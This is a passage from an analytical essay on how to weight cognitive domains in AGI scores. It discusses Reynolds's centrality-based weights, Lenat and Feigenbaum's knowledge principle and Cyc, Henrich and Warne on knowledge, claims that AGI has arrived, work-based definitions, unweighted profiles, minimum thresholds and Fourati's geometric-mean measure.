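Investment theory supports the first premise better for reasoning than for storage. Cattell treats reasoning as what people invest, and memory as one of several things that help the investment succeed. The theory doesn't cover AI, so the third premise needs its own evidence. No experiment could establish the fourth premise, and a hospital that needs a working nurse today could reject it while accepting investment theory's full account of how people learn.

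Hebb believed that some abilities produce others, but he did not conclude that those abilities should count for more. He described an adult's intelligence as consisting partly of a store of solutions to common problems. Intellectual power had produced the store, but the store was still "an important part of what we call intelligence". He added that people whose power declines from the age of sixteen or so do not at once become less intelligent. Cattell similarly thought that adults' best performances come from their crystallized abilities. Both men were explaining how abilities develop, and someone can accept their explanation while giving the resulting abilities as much weight as the ones that produced them.

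### Reynolds's case for unequal weights

Brett Reynolds, who teaches at Humber Polytechnic in Toronto, has quantified the idea. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) first points out that a very slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, while a system that can't store anything can't build on its experience, even if it is fast and knowledgeable now. Equal weights deduct the same ten points for a complete lack of either speed or storage. Reynolds argues that equal weighting isn't neutral, because it amounts to "a strong claim that all abilities matter equally".

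His alternative borrows an idea from the philosophy of science, the homeostatic property cluster. This is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The members of a biological species, for example, share many traits because they share ancestors and breed with each other. Reynolds thinks intelligence is a cluster of this kind, made up of abilities and the mechanisms that hold them together under stress, and that an ability should count for more if it does more to hold the cluster together. He calls this its centrality, and distinguishes three forms:

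- *Structural centrality* is how early an ability comes in the causal order. His example is storage, because knowledge and skills can build up only if the system keeps them.
- *Impact centrality* is how much other abilities suffer when this one gets worse. If a system's reasoning fell by half, its mathematics, reading comprehension and planning would suffer too.
- *Stabilizing centrality* is how much an improvement in the ability makes the whole system more reliable. Better retrieval, for instance, reduces the number of made-up answers.

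One ability can score high on some of these and low on others. Reynolds suggests that processing speed produces no other abilities and does little for stability, but that a large loss of speed would still hurt performance in many areas. Only structural centrality corresponds to the first premise above. Impact centrality also covers abilities a system needs to *use* its other abilities, whether or not they helped it acquire them. For example, a mathematician with a high fever may be unable to follow a proof, but we can't infer from this how they learned mathematics.

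### The formula and its weights

The direct way to measure impact would be to damage one ability and see what happens to the rest. Researchers can't ethically do this to people, and it is hard to do to an AI system from the outside. Reynolds therefore begins with a substitute. The weight of each domain is

*w* = *λg* + (1 − *λ*)*s*.

Here *g* comes from the domain's loading on the general factor, which measures how closely people's results in that domain follow the factor. Reynolds divides each loading by the total for all ten domains, so the shares add up to 1. The term *s* is the domain's share of structural centrality, which is a matter of judgement. The number *λ* sets how much the human data count relative to that judgement, and Reynolds lets it range from 0.6 to 0.9. He thinks a lower value would give judgement too much influence relative to decades of factor analysis.

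As an invented example, suppose storage has 6% of the loadings, and a scorer who considers it very important gives it 20% of the structural centrality. Its weight is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 20% = 11.6% when *λ* is 0.6, but only 7.4% when *λ* is 0.9. Once *λ* is above about 0.71, storage gets less than an equal share of 10%, even though the scorer judged it to be twice as central as the average domain.

Reynolds gives one set of weights as an illustration and says that other researchers could reasonably choose differently.

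| Domain | Reynolds's weight | Change from equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 14% | +4 |
| General knowledge | 13% | +3 |
| Mathematical ability | 13% | +3 |
| Working memory | 12% | +2 |
| Reading and writing | 12% | +2 |
| Visual processing | 8% | −2 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | −2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | −3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | −3 |
| Speed | 6% | −4 |

Reynolds gives reasoning the largest weight, as the argument would suggest, but he gives storage less than it would have under equal weights. He does this even though he describes storage as "upstream" of other abilities and uses its absence as his main complaint against equal weights. General knowledge, which storage is supposed to make possible, gets nearly twice as much weight as storage. Reasoning and storage together make up 21% of the score, compared with 20% under equal weights, so the scheme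 hardly changes the share given to the two abilities that most clearly enable learning.

Of the two systems described at the beginning, the knowledgeable one leads the fast learner by one point in overall AGI score with equal weights and by more than four points with Reynolds's weights.

This results from using human correlations. A loading describes how differences between people in one ability go with differences in the others. Nearly everyone who takes these tests can store new memories at least fairly well, so the data contain little evidence of how well the other abilities work without storage. Storage could therefore be indispensable and still have a modest loading, just as a car needs petrol to run even though the amount in its tank barely affects its top speed. Because *λ* is never below 0.6, the loadings always make up most of the formula, which limits how far a judgement that storage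 comes first can correct them.

CHC theory treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues split into two domains and Reynolds keeps split. This makes some difference, since the two domains together have 14% of the weight, as much as reasoning. But they had 20% under equal weights, so the split doesn't explain why their combined weight fell.

Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are correlations, not measurements of causation, and says he uses them only until something better is available. He is inconsistent about how much storage should count. In a made-up example, he lists storage and retrieval alongside reasoning as domains with high loadings, but his weights put storage and retrieval near the bottom. He also writes that a 95% score for speed won't make up for 40% on storage, but with his illustrative weights the speed score adds 5.7 points, more than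 the 4.2 lost on storage. This may be partly because he deals with forgetting mainly through a separate index of durable learning, which he wants evaluators to publish next to the AGI score.

### How experiments could change the weights

Reynolds proposes to replace his starting weights using evidence from AI systems. Developers could weaken one component at a time, for instance by limiting how much a system can retain or how many steps it can reason through, and measure the damage to the other components. They could also improve one component and see whether the system becomes more stable. The revised formula adds a third term for stabilizing centrality, and Reynolds would choose the balance between the terms that best predicts success on long tasks, user satisfaction and other practical results. He gives impact centrality no separate term, even though the experiments that weaken components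 measure it.

This would improve the argument because it would test the first premise directly on AI systems. It would also change what the weights mean. Weights chosen to predict users' satisfaction this year would favour whatever helps this year, which might well be knowledge. To favour abilities whose benefits appear slowly, the developers would have to measure success over a period long enough to include those benefits. They would therefore still have to make the choice in the fourth premise when they decided what to predict.

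One of Reynolds's two predictions about storage is that any change which makes a system retain more of what people teach it will improve its planning and its use of tools across sessions more than its speed or its answers to one-off factual questions. If it doesn't, he says, his account of which abilities depend on which others is wrong. This is a good test because the argument requires this specific pattern.

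The other prediction is that systems which retain little will do much worse on new multi-step reasoning problems after a three-day gap than systems which retain a lot, even if they reasoned equally well at first. That seems doubtful for a model whose parameters don't change. It would be the same model after three days, so there is no obvious reason for it to do worse on problems it has never seen. Reynolds accepts that if it did just as well, this would count against him. It would mean that a system can keep its ability to reason without any ability to store information, and that the two abilities don't depend on each other in AI in the way he thinks they do.

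### The amnesia case

Hendrycks and colleagues weight abilities equally, but they provide some of the best support for giving more weight to abilities that produce others. They call storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" in the models they tested, and say other weightings could be reasonable.

Their example of a system with amnesia is more persuasive when compared with a deaf system. To score 90% with zero for storage, a system needs full marks in all nine other domains. A system with full marks in everything except hearing would also score 90%, but it would resemble a very able deaf adult, and hardly anyone would say that it lacked general intelligence. The system with amnesia would not remember any user from one meeting to the next and would never get better at its job. If amnesia seems a much worse defect than deafness, equal weights fail to reflect that difference.

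It is less clear that they lack the ability to produce other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its horsepower. A part of an engine can hold back the others without having made them. The imagined system also has excellent knowledge and mathematics but no storage, so it must have acquired them in some other way, presumably in training. Storage would matter for what it could learn afterwards. The example therefore supports giving weight to a system's future, as in the fourth premise, more than it supports the claim that existing abilities come from storage.

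Another problem is that the storage domain doesn't measure all of continual learning. Christian Henning (2025), in *Continual Learning*, agrees that the zero for storage reveals the most important gap in the models of the time, but argues that storing facts is only part of continual learning. Researchers had already built neural networks that could write facts to an external memory and read them back when needed. Henning writes that if a system already had every skill it would ever need, mastering such a memory would be real progress on storage, but still not continual learning. For that, the system must also learn *from* what it has stored, by improving how it represents things, applying lessons from one task to another and adapting as the world changes. A household robot needs storage to know which plants it watered last week, but it needs continual learning to work out, after a few have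 died, that it has been watering them too much.

The first premise is plausible for storage only if "storage" includes this second step, since a list of facts doesn't produce new skills by itself. But the extra weight would go to the existing tests, which mostly measure recall. If storage made up 30% of the AGI score, 24 points would be for recall and three for carrying out a procedure learned earlier. Someone who wants the weight to reward continual learning would first have to add tests of whether the system improves with experience.

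## The view that knowledge and skill are what make a system capable

Some of the people who built the most successful AI programs of the 1970s concluded from experience that a program's performance depended mainly on how much knowledge it contained, and they came to think that its ability to learn did too. The case for giving reasoning and storage extra weight assumes nearly the opposite, that they do much more to produce knowledge than knowledge does to produce them.

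### The knowledge principle

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a system does a task very well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can bring to that task. They called this central claim the knowledge principle. They counted methods and rules of thumb as knowledge, so the principle covers skills as well as facts.

One of their examples was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others built to work out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone leave almost 43 million possible structures. Each kind of chemical knowledge narrowed the choice:

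| Knowledge added | Structures still possible |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

With only one structure left, a cleverer search would make no difference. A computer 43 million times as fast could have searched the original list instead, but it was far easier to ask chemists what they knew and write it down. Later "expert systems", such as the medical program Mycin, also combined a large stock of expert knowledge with very simple reasoning.

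Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that the usefulness of new knowledge depends on how much a program already has. A program needs a minimum to state a problem properly. Beyond that, each addition helps more than the last until the program is about as good as an ordinary practitioner, which for many narrow tasks takes only 50 to 1,000 if–then rules. Further knowledge mostly helps with rare cases. If this is right, no fixed weight can represent the value of knowledge, because a weighted sum gives the same credit for the hundredth rule as for the ten-thousandth.

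They also proposed a bolder hypothesis, that "knowledge is all there is". They thought researchers already understood deduction, analogy and other kinds of reasoning well enough, and that knowing when to use each kind is itself knowledge. Whether the hypothesis holds depends partly on what counts as knowledge. If a strategy for solving unfamiliar problems counts, then knowledge will explain nearly everything, including much of what psychologists call fluid reasoning.

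### Why Lenat thought learners need knowledge first

Lenat began by building programs that learned. The first, AM, applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts and made discoveries that surprised him. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Both eventually stalled. Lenat concluded that they had started with too little knowledge, though he had expected the obstacle to be computing time or the need to learn new ways of representing ideas. He and Feigenbaum compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to set them alight.

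Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a learner needs existing knowledge to judge which new ideas are worth pursuing. A learner without it has to test each idea, which takes a long time. They answered the possible objection that babies learn so much from so little by saying that evolution has prepared babies' brains and senses for learning about the world, and that children then spend years doing it.

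The knowledge also has to be broad. Expert systems did well within their specialty but failed absurdly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. An engineer who meets an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on everyday experience of machines, such as turning them off and on again. Lenat and Feigenbaum's "breadth hypothesis" was that people cope with the unexpected by drawing on increasingly general knowledge or on analogies with distant subjects. They admitted having less evidence for this than for the knowledge principle. If the hypothesis is true, some of what looks like reasoning from scratch depends on a large store of common sense.

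They therefore planned to build a broad knowledge base by hand, then let the system add to it by reading, and finally have it make discoveries. Some invented numbers show why they wanted to begin by hand. Suppose people can enter 100 facts a day, and a system can learn 0.1% of what it already knows each day. With 1,000 facts, the system learns one a day, so people are 100 times faster. At 100,000 facts the two rates are equal, and at a million the system learns 1,000 a day.

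On this account, learning matters a great deal in the end, but knowledge makes it possible. That contradicts the premise that other abilities do little to produce reasoning and storage. Anyone who weights abilities by what they produce would then have to consider giving general knowledge more weight too.

### What became of Cyc

Lenat had already begun building the knowledge base, called Cyc, in 1984, knowing it was a gamble. *Doug Lenat*, a profile of him, quotes him as saying that anyone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it. In 1987, he and Feigenbaum estimated that Cyc would need fewer than a million entries, about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade.

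Lenat reported in *CYC* that by 1995 his team had spent about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million common-sense statements. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that Cyc was ready for commercial use. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), the project eventually took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, ten times the labour and four times the money in the 1987 estimate, and produced about 30 million statements. Cyc was meant to begin learning for itself at some point, by reading and running experiments, but it never did.

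Liu concludes that the attempt to reach AGI by scaling up symbolic logic failed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who worked with Lenat on a paper about Cyc's lessons, is more sympathetic. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he describes Cyc as awesome in scope but unwieldy, and says the biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary.

Cyc's failure is strong evidence against writing down common sense by hand in formal logic, but weaker evidence against the knowledge principle, because the problem may have been the form of the knowledge rather than the emphasis on it. Language models later gained great breadth, which *Large Language Models Are General But Not That General* attributes to training on the many topics covered by the public web. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, suspects that recent progress has come more from wider and better data than from models learning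 more from the same data.

Lenat and Feigenbaum seem to have been right that broad competence requires broad knowledge, but wrong about how a machine could get it. They ruled out learning as a way to reach the first stage, and listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who wanted the world to be simpler than it is. Large neural networks have since learned much of this knowledge from text.

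### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Lenat's ideas came up again in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it suddenly overtook everyone else. They and their colleagues later published the debate as a book. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since wasted his life on Cyc. He thought Eurisko had lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities when they look for a solution.

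Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of why Cyc was worth building, and that Yudkowsky should at least explain what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky replied only with a list of his earlier essays. Hanson understood them to make two relevant points. The first is that knowing how to generate specific facts from general principles is better than being told many of those facts, just as someone who can add doesn't need a table of sums. The second is that words depend on hidden machinery in the mind. A person who reads "water flows downhill" can imagine a spilled glass or a flooded cellar, but a program that stores only the sentence can't do anything like this because it lacks that machinery.

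Hanson doubted that Lenat's team would disagree with any of this. He answered that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously what its builder had learned from it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces the passage in which he summed up Lenat's lesson as "architecture is overrated". Architecture here means the basic design by which a system represents and processes information, not the content it has gathered. One good idea might be enough for a sudden leap if a mind's power is mostly in its design, but a leap is less likely if the power is mostly in its content, because even a brilliant new design will still have to accumulate that content. Hanson granted that other designs might well work better than Cyc's, but he expected any serious AI project to want knowledge on the same scale.

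Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson had also expected AI to use Cyc's orderly database well before it could use ordinary human writing, and the reverse happened. Hanson's broader claim about the importance of content held up better, since language models needed a vast amount of it to become useful. But they also needed an architecture that could learn from that content. The effects of content and architecture therefore seem to multiply, which makes it hard to say how much of a model's ability is due to either one.

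### Henrich on inherited culture

People get most of their knowledge and skill from other people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that this, more than individual reasoning, explains why humans have spread across the world. Few people could work out for themselves how to survive in the Arctic or a desert. People who live there rely on tools, recipes and customs that earlier generations improved bit by bit, often without anyone understanding why they worked.

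Henrich uses stranded explorers to illustrate this. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that made it safe, but the explorers did not follow the whole procedure. They grew weaker although they were eating plenty, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. There is no reason to think the explorers reasoned any worse than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a piece of knowledge that no one could easily have worked out while starving.

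This is a good argument against treating individual reasoning as the main source of human ability, but a weaker one against giving weight to learning, since each generation has to learn its culture from the last. Henrich himself emphasises how well people learn from each other. In one comparison he discusses, two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning by watching someone else. His account supports giving extra weight to storage rather than reasoning, the two abilities considered in the last section, provided that the storage tests include learning how to do things from other people.

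### Warne on facts and higher thinking

In a related argument about schools, the psychologist Russell Warne argued in 2025 that people can't think well about a subject until they know a fair amount about it. Many teachers say instead that they teach children how to think and not what to think, and search engines and AI can make memorising facts seem even less worthwhile.

Related facts form a mental framework, and new information is easier to understand and remember when it fits into one. Knowledge also frees up working memory, which can hold only a few items at a time. A pupil who knows the multiplication tables can concentrate on an algebra problem without stopping to calculate. Warne thinks this is why lessons in which young children discover principles for themselves tend to go badly. Creativity also depends on knowledge of a field, because people need to know which problems are unsolved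 and what others have tried. Looking things up only partly replaces knowledge, since a reader needs some to notice when a search result or a chatbot is wrong.

Warne accepts that fluid reasoning helps people gain knowledge. People who reason well need to meet a new word fewer times, on average, before they learn what it means. But he adds that knowledge can also improve fluid reasoning, because someone who has stored enough facts about a topic can infer general principles from them. The improved reasoning then helps them learn more. If so, some of what investment theory attributes to reasoning is due to knowledge.

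The first half of Warne's argument is more convincing than the second. Knowledge of chemistry clearly helps with new problems in chemistry. Better fluid reasoning would mean doing better on problems where learned facts don't help, such as Raven's matrices, and Warne acknowledges that teachers have found fluid ability harder to change than knowledge. A definition of AGI might still value the narrower benefit, because most new problems people meet at work are in a field they already know.

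### The claim that language models already have general intelligence

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the first explicit claim that language models have a form of general intelligence to a study of GPT-4, which could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further and answer yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They begin by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a person can do, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of their article on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

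Chen and colleagues look for breadth across subjects and depth within them. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, their university, describes the three levels of evidence they consider. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals in international olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two, and that nobody should demand the third from a machine when they don't demand it from people.

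They also answer the objection that a child can learn a concept from a few examples while a model needs huge amounts of data. They argue that slower learning need not mean less intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. Sutskever makes nearly the same comparison with his two programming students but draws the opposite conclusion.

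The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the gap between ten years and one is nothing like the gap between a baby and a language model. She thinks the difference in data is so large that the two must be doing different things, with the baby recognising a pattern and the model relying on sheer quantity. She may be right, but Chen and colleagues could reply that her claim is about how the ability arose, not how great it is.

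Their example is also weak because it concerns only chess, which both masters have finished learning and play equally well. If both took up a new game, the one who mastered chess in a year would probably be ahead for a long time, and "general" intelligence is supposed to cover new games too. Learning is itself one of the mental tasks people do. Mastering an unfamiliar job over several months uses the mind as much as sitting an exam does, so a system that couldn't do it would fail a large class of tasks under the definition Chen and colleagues start with.

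Johnson reports that they object to industry leaders setting standards, such as perfect reliability and "instant learning", that exceed what anyone expects of an individual person. The objection is fair to a point, but people who can't learn a skill instantly can still learn it over several weeks.

David Duffy, a commenter in the Daily Nous discussion, defends a similar position on memory. He compares models that cannot recall earlier conversations to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages the ability to form new memories, and says that people with this deficit can still have general intelligence. Most people would agree about these patients, which makes the amnesia case from the last section less decisive. However, an intelligent person who cannot store new memories can still be unable to hold most jobs. The case for weighting memory storage heavily is therefore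 stronger if an AGI score measures what a system can accomplish over time than if it measures whether the system is intelligent now.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by results. A program that looked up its replies in a table listing a good reply to everything anyone could type would pass any written test, but only the people who made the table would deserve to be called intelligent. Maudlin accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but says its size doesn't affect his point that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. The table has only static competence, so if he is right, a definition of intelligence has to take some account of where competence comes from.

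Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus make a more practical objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and, like Chollet, think that high marks prove little when developers have trained a system for the test. They cite medical models that stayed accurate when researchers removed key information from the questions, which suggests that the models were not really using that information. Other small changes made the models unstable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* adds that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Some of the critics' other evidence quickly became outdated, such as their point that the open mathematical problems solved by AI were not necessarily very hard. Still, testers have to check more skills before calling a system general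 when one skill is a weaker predictor of another.

### Definitions based on valuable work

If Maudlin's table did an accountant's job well, an employer or client would have no reason to care that it wasn't intelligent. Work-based definitions of AGI apply the same standard. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most valuable work, but doesn't specify how a system must acquire that ability. Two systems that draft equally good contracts therefore get the same credit, even if one trained on millions of contracts and the other taught itself the law last week.

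Such a definition still contains weights, but they come from the economy. Nursing counts for a lot because people pay for a great deal of it, while solving Raven's matrices counts for almost nothing. Learning counts when the work requires it, as much work does. A new employee, for example, has to learn and remember what the clients want and how the office runs. A one-day trial would mostly reward what a system already knew, while a one-year trial would also reward what it learned on the job. Studies of experts and job performance can examine whether existing knowledge or learning ability better predicts how well people work.

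Some versions of this view define AGI by economic results, which are even further removed from the mind. *AI Learning Efficiency* mentions that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI appears to tie AGI to a certain level of profit, which also depends on prices and competitors. Chen and colleagues judge by results too, but they reject this kind of standard because they regard profitability as a possible consequence of general intelligence, not part of it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus think economic definitions weaken the term, but they still use economic evidence against claims of AGI, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure could be low because the systems lack general intelligence or because firms are slow to adopt them.

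A system that never learned anything after its release could meet OpenAI's definition, at least for a while. Suppose that at release it outperforms people at 55% of valuable work, and that each year new tasks it can't do replace 5% of every kind of work. Its share falls to about 52% after one year and just under 50% after two, so it would no longer qualify. Its developer could retrain it or release a better model, and the abilities gained that way would also count fully under the definition.

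## The view that no ability should get extra weight

A definition can also treat learning as important without giving it, or any other ability, extra weight. It could give learning the same weight as every other ability, or require a separate score for learning and no total. It could also combine the scores so that a system's strengths can't make up for any missing ability.

### Equal weights

Equal weights favour breadth, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended. With ten equally weighted domains, a system with full marks in three and zero in the other seven scores 30%. Under any unequal weights, some group of three domains carries more than 30% of the total weight, so a system that specialises in those three scores higher.

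Equal weights also avoid a dispute over how much each ability should count, which nobody knows how to settle. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also uses CHC theory to measure how general an AI system is, gives half its generality score to a single domain for the senses and movement, and the other half to quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out. Researchers who are free to choose weights can also choose ones that raise a particular system's score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the AGI score has some protection against this, because its domains come from a theory that Hendrycks and colleagues cannot revise.

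But two schemes with equal weights can value learning and knowledge very differently, depending on how they divide up abilities. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also has ten entries: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. It doesn't weight them, but if each counted for 10%, learning would have a full 10% and knowledge of the world would have less, because it is only one part of memory. In the AGI score, general knowledge, literacy and mathematics together make up 30%.

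The tests also overlap. Eight of the ten points for working memory in the AGI score require images or sound, so a model that handles only text can lose 28 points for lacking sight and hearing, rather than just the 20 assigned to those two abilities.

Another problem, which Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, is that a point in one domain may not represent as much improvement as a point in another. A domain's real influence on the total depends on where the graders set full marks. If they made full marks for speed twice as hard to reach, a system that used to score 60 would score 30, and each improvement in speed would add half as much to the total, just as if they had halved its weight.

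These problems affect unequal weights too. They are reasons to distrust any single total, and don't by themselves favour a larger weight for learning.

### A profile with no total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* scores each of its ten faculties separately and never adds up the scores, so it doesn't need to weight them. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks aimed at each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they report the percentage of those people the system outperforms, which produces a profile of ten percentiles.

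If a system outperformed 99% of people at reasoning but only 2% at learning, its profile would show both numbers, not an average that hid the second. The learning faculty is also broader than the AGI score's storage domain. It includes forming concepts, learning from rewards and punishments, learning by watching others, and improving with practice. However, good tests of learning are still scarce, according to the framework.

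They argue that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is plausible and a good reason to report performance in every faculty, but it doesn't show that the faculties matter equally, because a weakness in one might rule out far more tasks than a weakness in another. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how much each faculty matters in practice.

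The profile also leaves some weights in place, because someone has to combine the tasks within each faculty and so decide, for instance, how much learning by practice counts relative to learning by watching.

A profile lets people with different purposes apply their own weights. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) do this for jobs in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They estimated the abilities of six AI systems on 18 dimensions, including several kinds of memory, and asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how much each ability mattered for their work. Combining the estimates with the employees' answers gives a score for how well a system suits a particular task. They reason that employees know what their work requires, even if they can't predict what an AI system will be able to do. Each new model needs a new profile, but the employees'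 answers can be reused for some time.

On this approach, storage might count for a lot in a job following clients for months and very little in one translating single documents. That seems sensible for an employer, but it doesn't settle what the weights should be in a definition of *general* intelligence, which isn't tied to any job. Prunty and colleagues also caution that their scores don't test whether a system is good enough at each ability. A system could look suitable overall and still fall short on an ability the job requires.

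GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains of the AGI score and the same in the other three, so their profiles show that GPT-5 was ahead without any weights. Often, though, each system is better at something, and the profiles then show where they differ but not which system is closer to AGI.

People will probably still ask whether a system is AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a threshold. To judge such a claim from a profile, someone has to decide which profiles are good enough to count as AGI.

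*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes an example profile of a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. The paper doesn't call this AGI, but it would be a natural threshold. Most people would not meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. They are related, so the true share is larger.

### A required minimum

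A rule that requires a system to reach some level in every ability is called non-compensatory, because strength in one ability can't make up for falling short in another. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues already contains such a rule, because a system counts as AGI only if it scores 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. The weights therefore affect how close a system appears to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies, unless someone sets the threshold lower, for example at 90%.

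With a lower threshold, a separate minimum for storage would deal with the amnesia case. A rule might require 90% overall and at least 50% in storage. A system that scored 90% overall with no storage would then fail, without a point in storage having to count for more than a point in hearing.

If every ability has a minimum score, even a system that lacks only hearing fails, which seems too harsh. If only storage and reasoning have one, the rule still gives learning special treatment, though not through a larger weight. A minimum also creates a sharp boundary. If the minimum is 50%, a system that scores 49% in storage fails and one that scores 50% passes, even if the difference is within the test's margin of error.

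Counting passes is more lenient. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This rule treats the tasks equally and allows any two failures. If it were applied to the ten domains of the AGI score, a system could fail both reasoning and storage and still pass.

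Minimums make most sense when a particular failure is unacceptable for a particular use. Reynolds imagines a law firm testing an AI research assistant on requests about termination clauses and notice periods. The firm won't accept a memo that cites a case nobody can find, however good the rest is, and good results on one kind of request don't excuse bad results on the other. In this example, the assistant passes on termination clauses but fails on notice periods, so the firm can use it only for termination clauses. Reynolds adds that whether a failure is unacceptable is a value judgement, which can't be settled by the test results.

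Recent evidence suggests that averages can hide failures of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success across a group. Chance alone would produce much of this drop, since four independent tries with a 97% success rate will all succeed only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who needs a system to be right every time. Most of the errors were in visual perception, so the study provides little evidence about learning.

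### Averages that penalise a missing ability

The geometric mean lies between an ordinary average and a strict minimum. For ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product. Among sets of scores with the same ordinary average, more uneven scores have a lower geometric mean. Scores of 50 and 50 have an ordinary average of 50 and a geometric mean of 50. Scores of 90 and 10 also have an ordinary average of 50, but their geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30.

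If any score is zero, the product and the geometric mean are also zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for storage, so their overall scores are zero. Adding weights doesn't change this, however small the weight on storage.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that an ordinary average hides severe gaps. His measure uses a family of averages, each calculated by raising every score to a power *p*, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores count for more, and as *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean.

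| Power *p* | Average of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 50 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 22.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 18 | 0% | 0% |

Fourati doesn't pick one value of *p*. He averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.)

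GPT-5's geometric mean in the table is 16% rather than zero because Fourati replaces any zero score with a millionth of full marks. He needs a floor because zero can't be raised to a negative power, but its size affects the result. With a floor of 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a storage test, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept storage and retrieval together, as CHC theory does, GPT-5 would have scored 20% in the combined domain, the average of 0 and 40. Its true geometric mean over nine domains would then be about 54% instead of zero. Dividing abilities further lowers the score. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain, GPT-5's score for hearing falls from 60% to almost nothing, because it transcribed speech perfectly but got no marks for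 rhythm, musical judgement or telling similar speech sounds apart.

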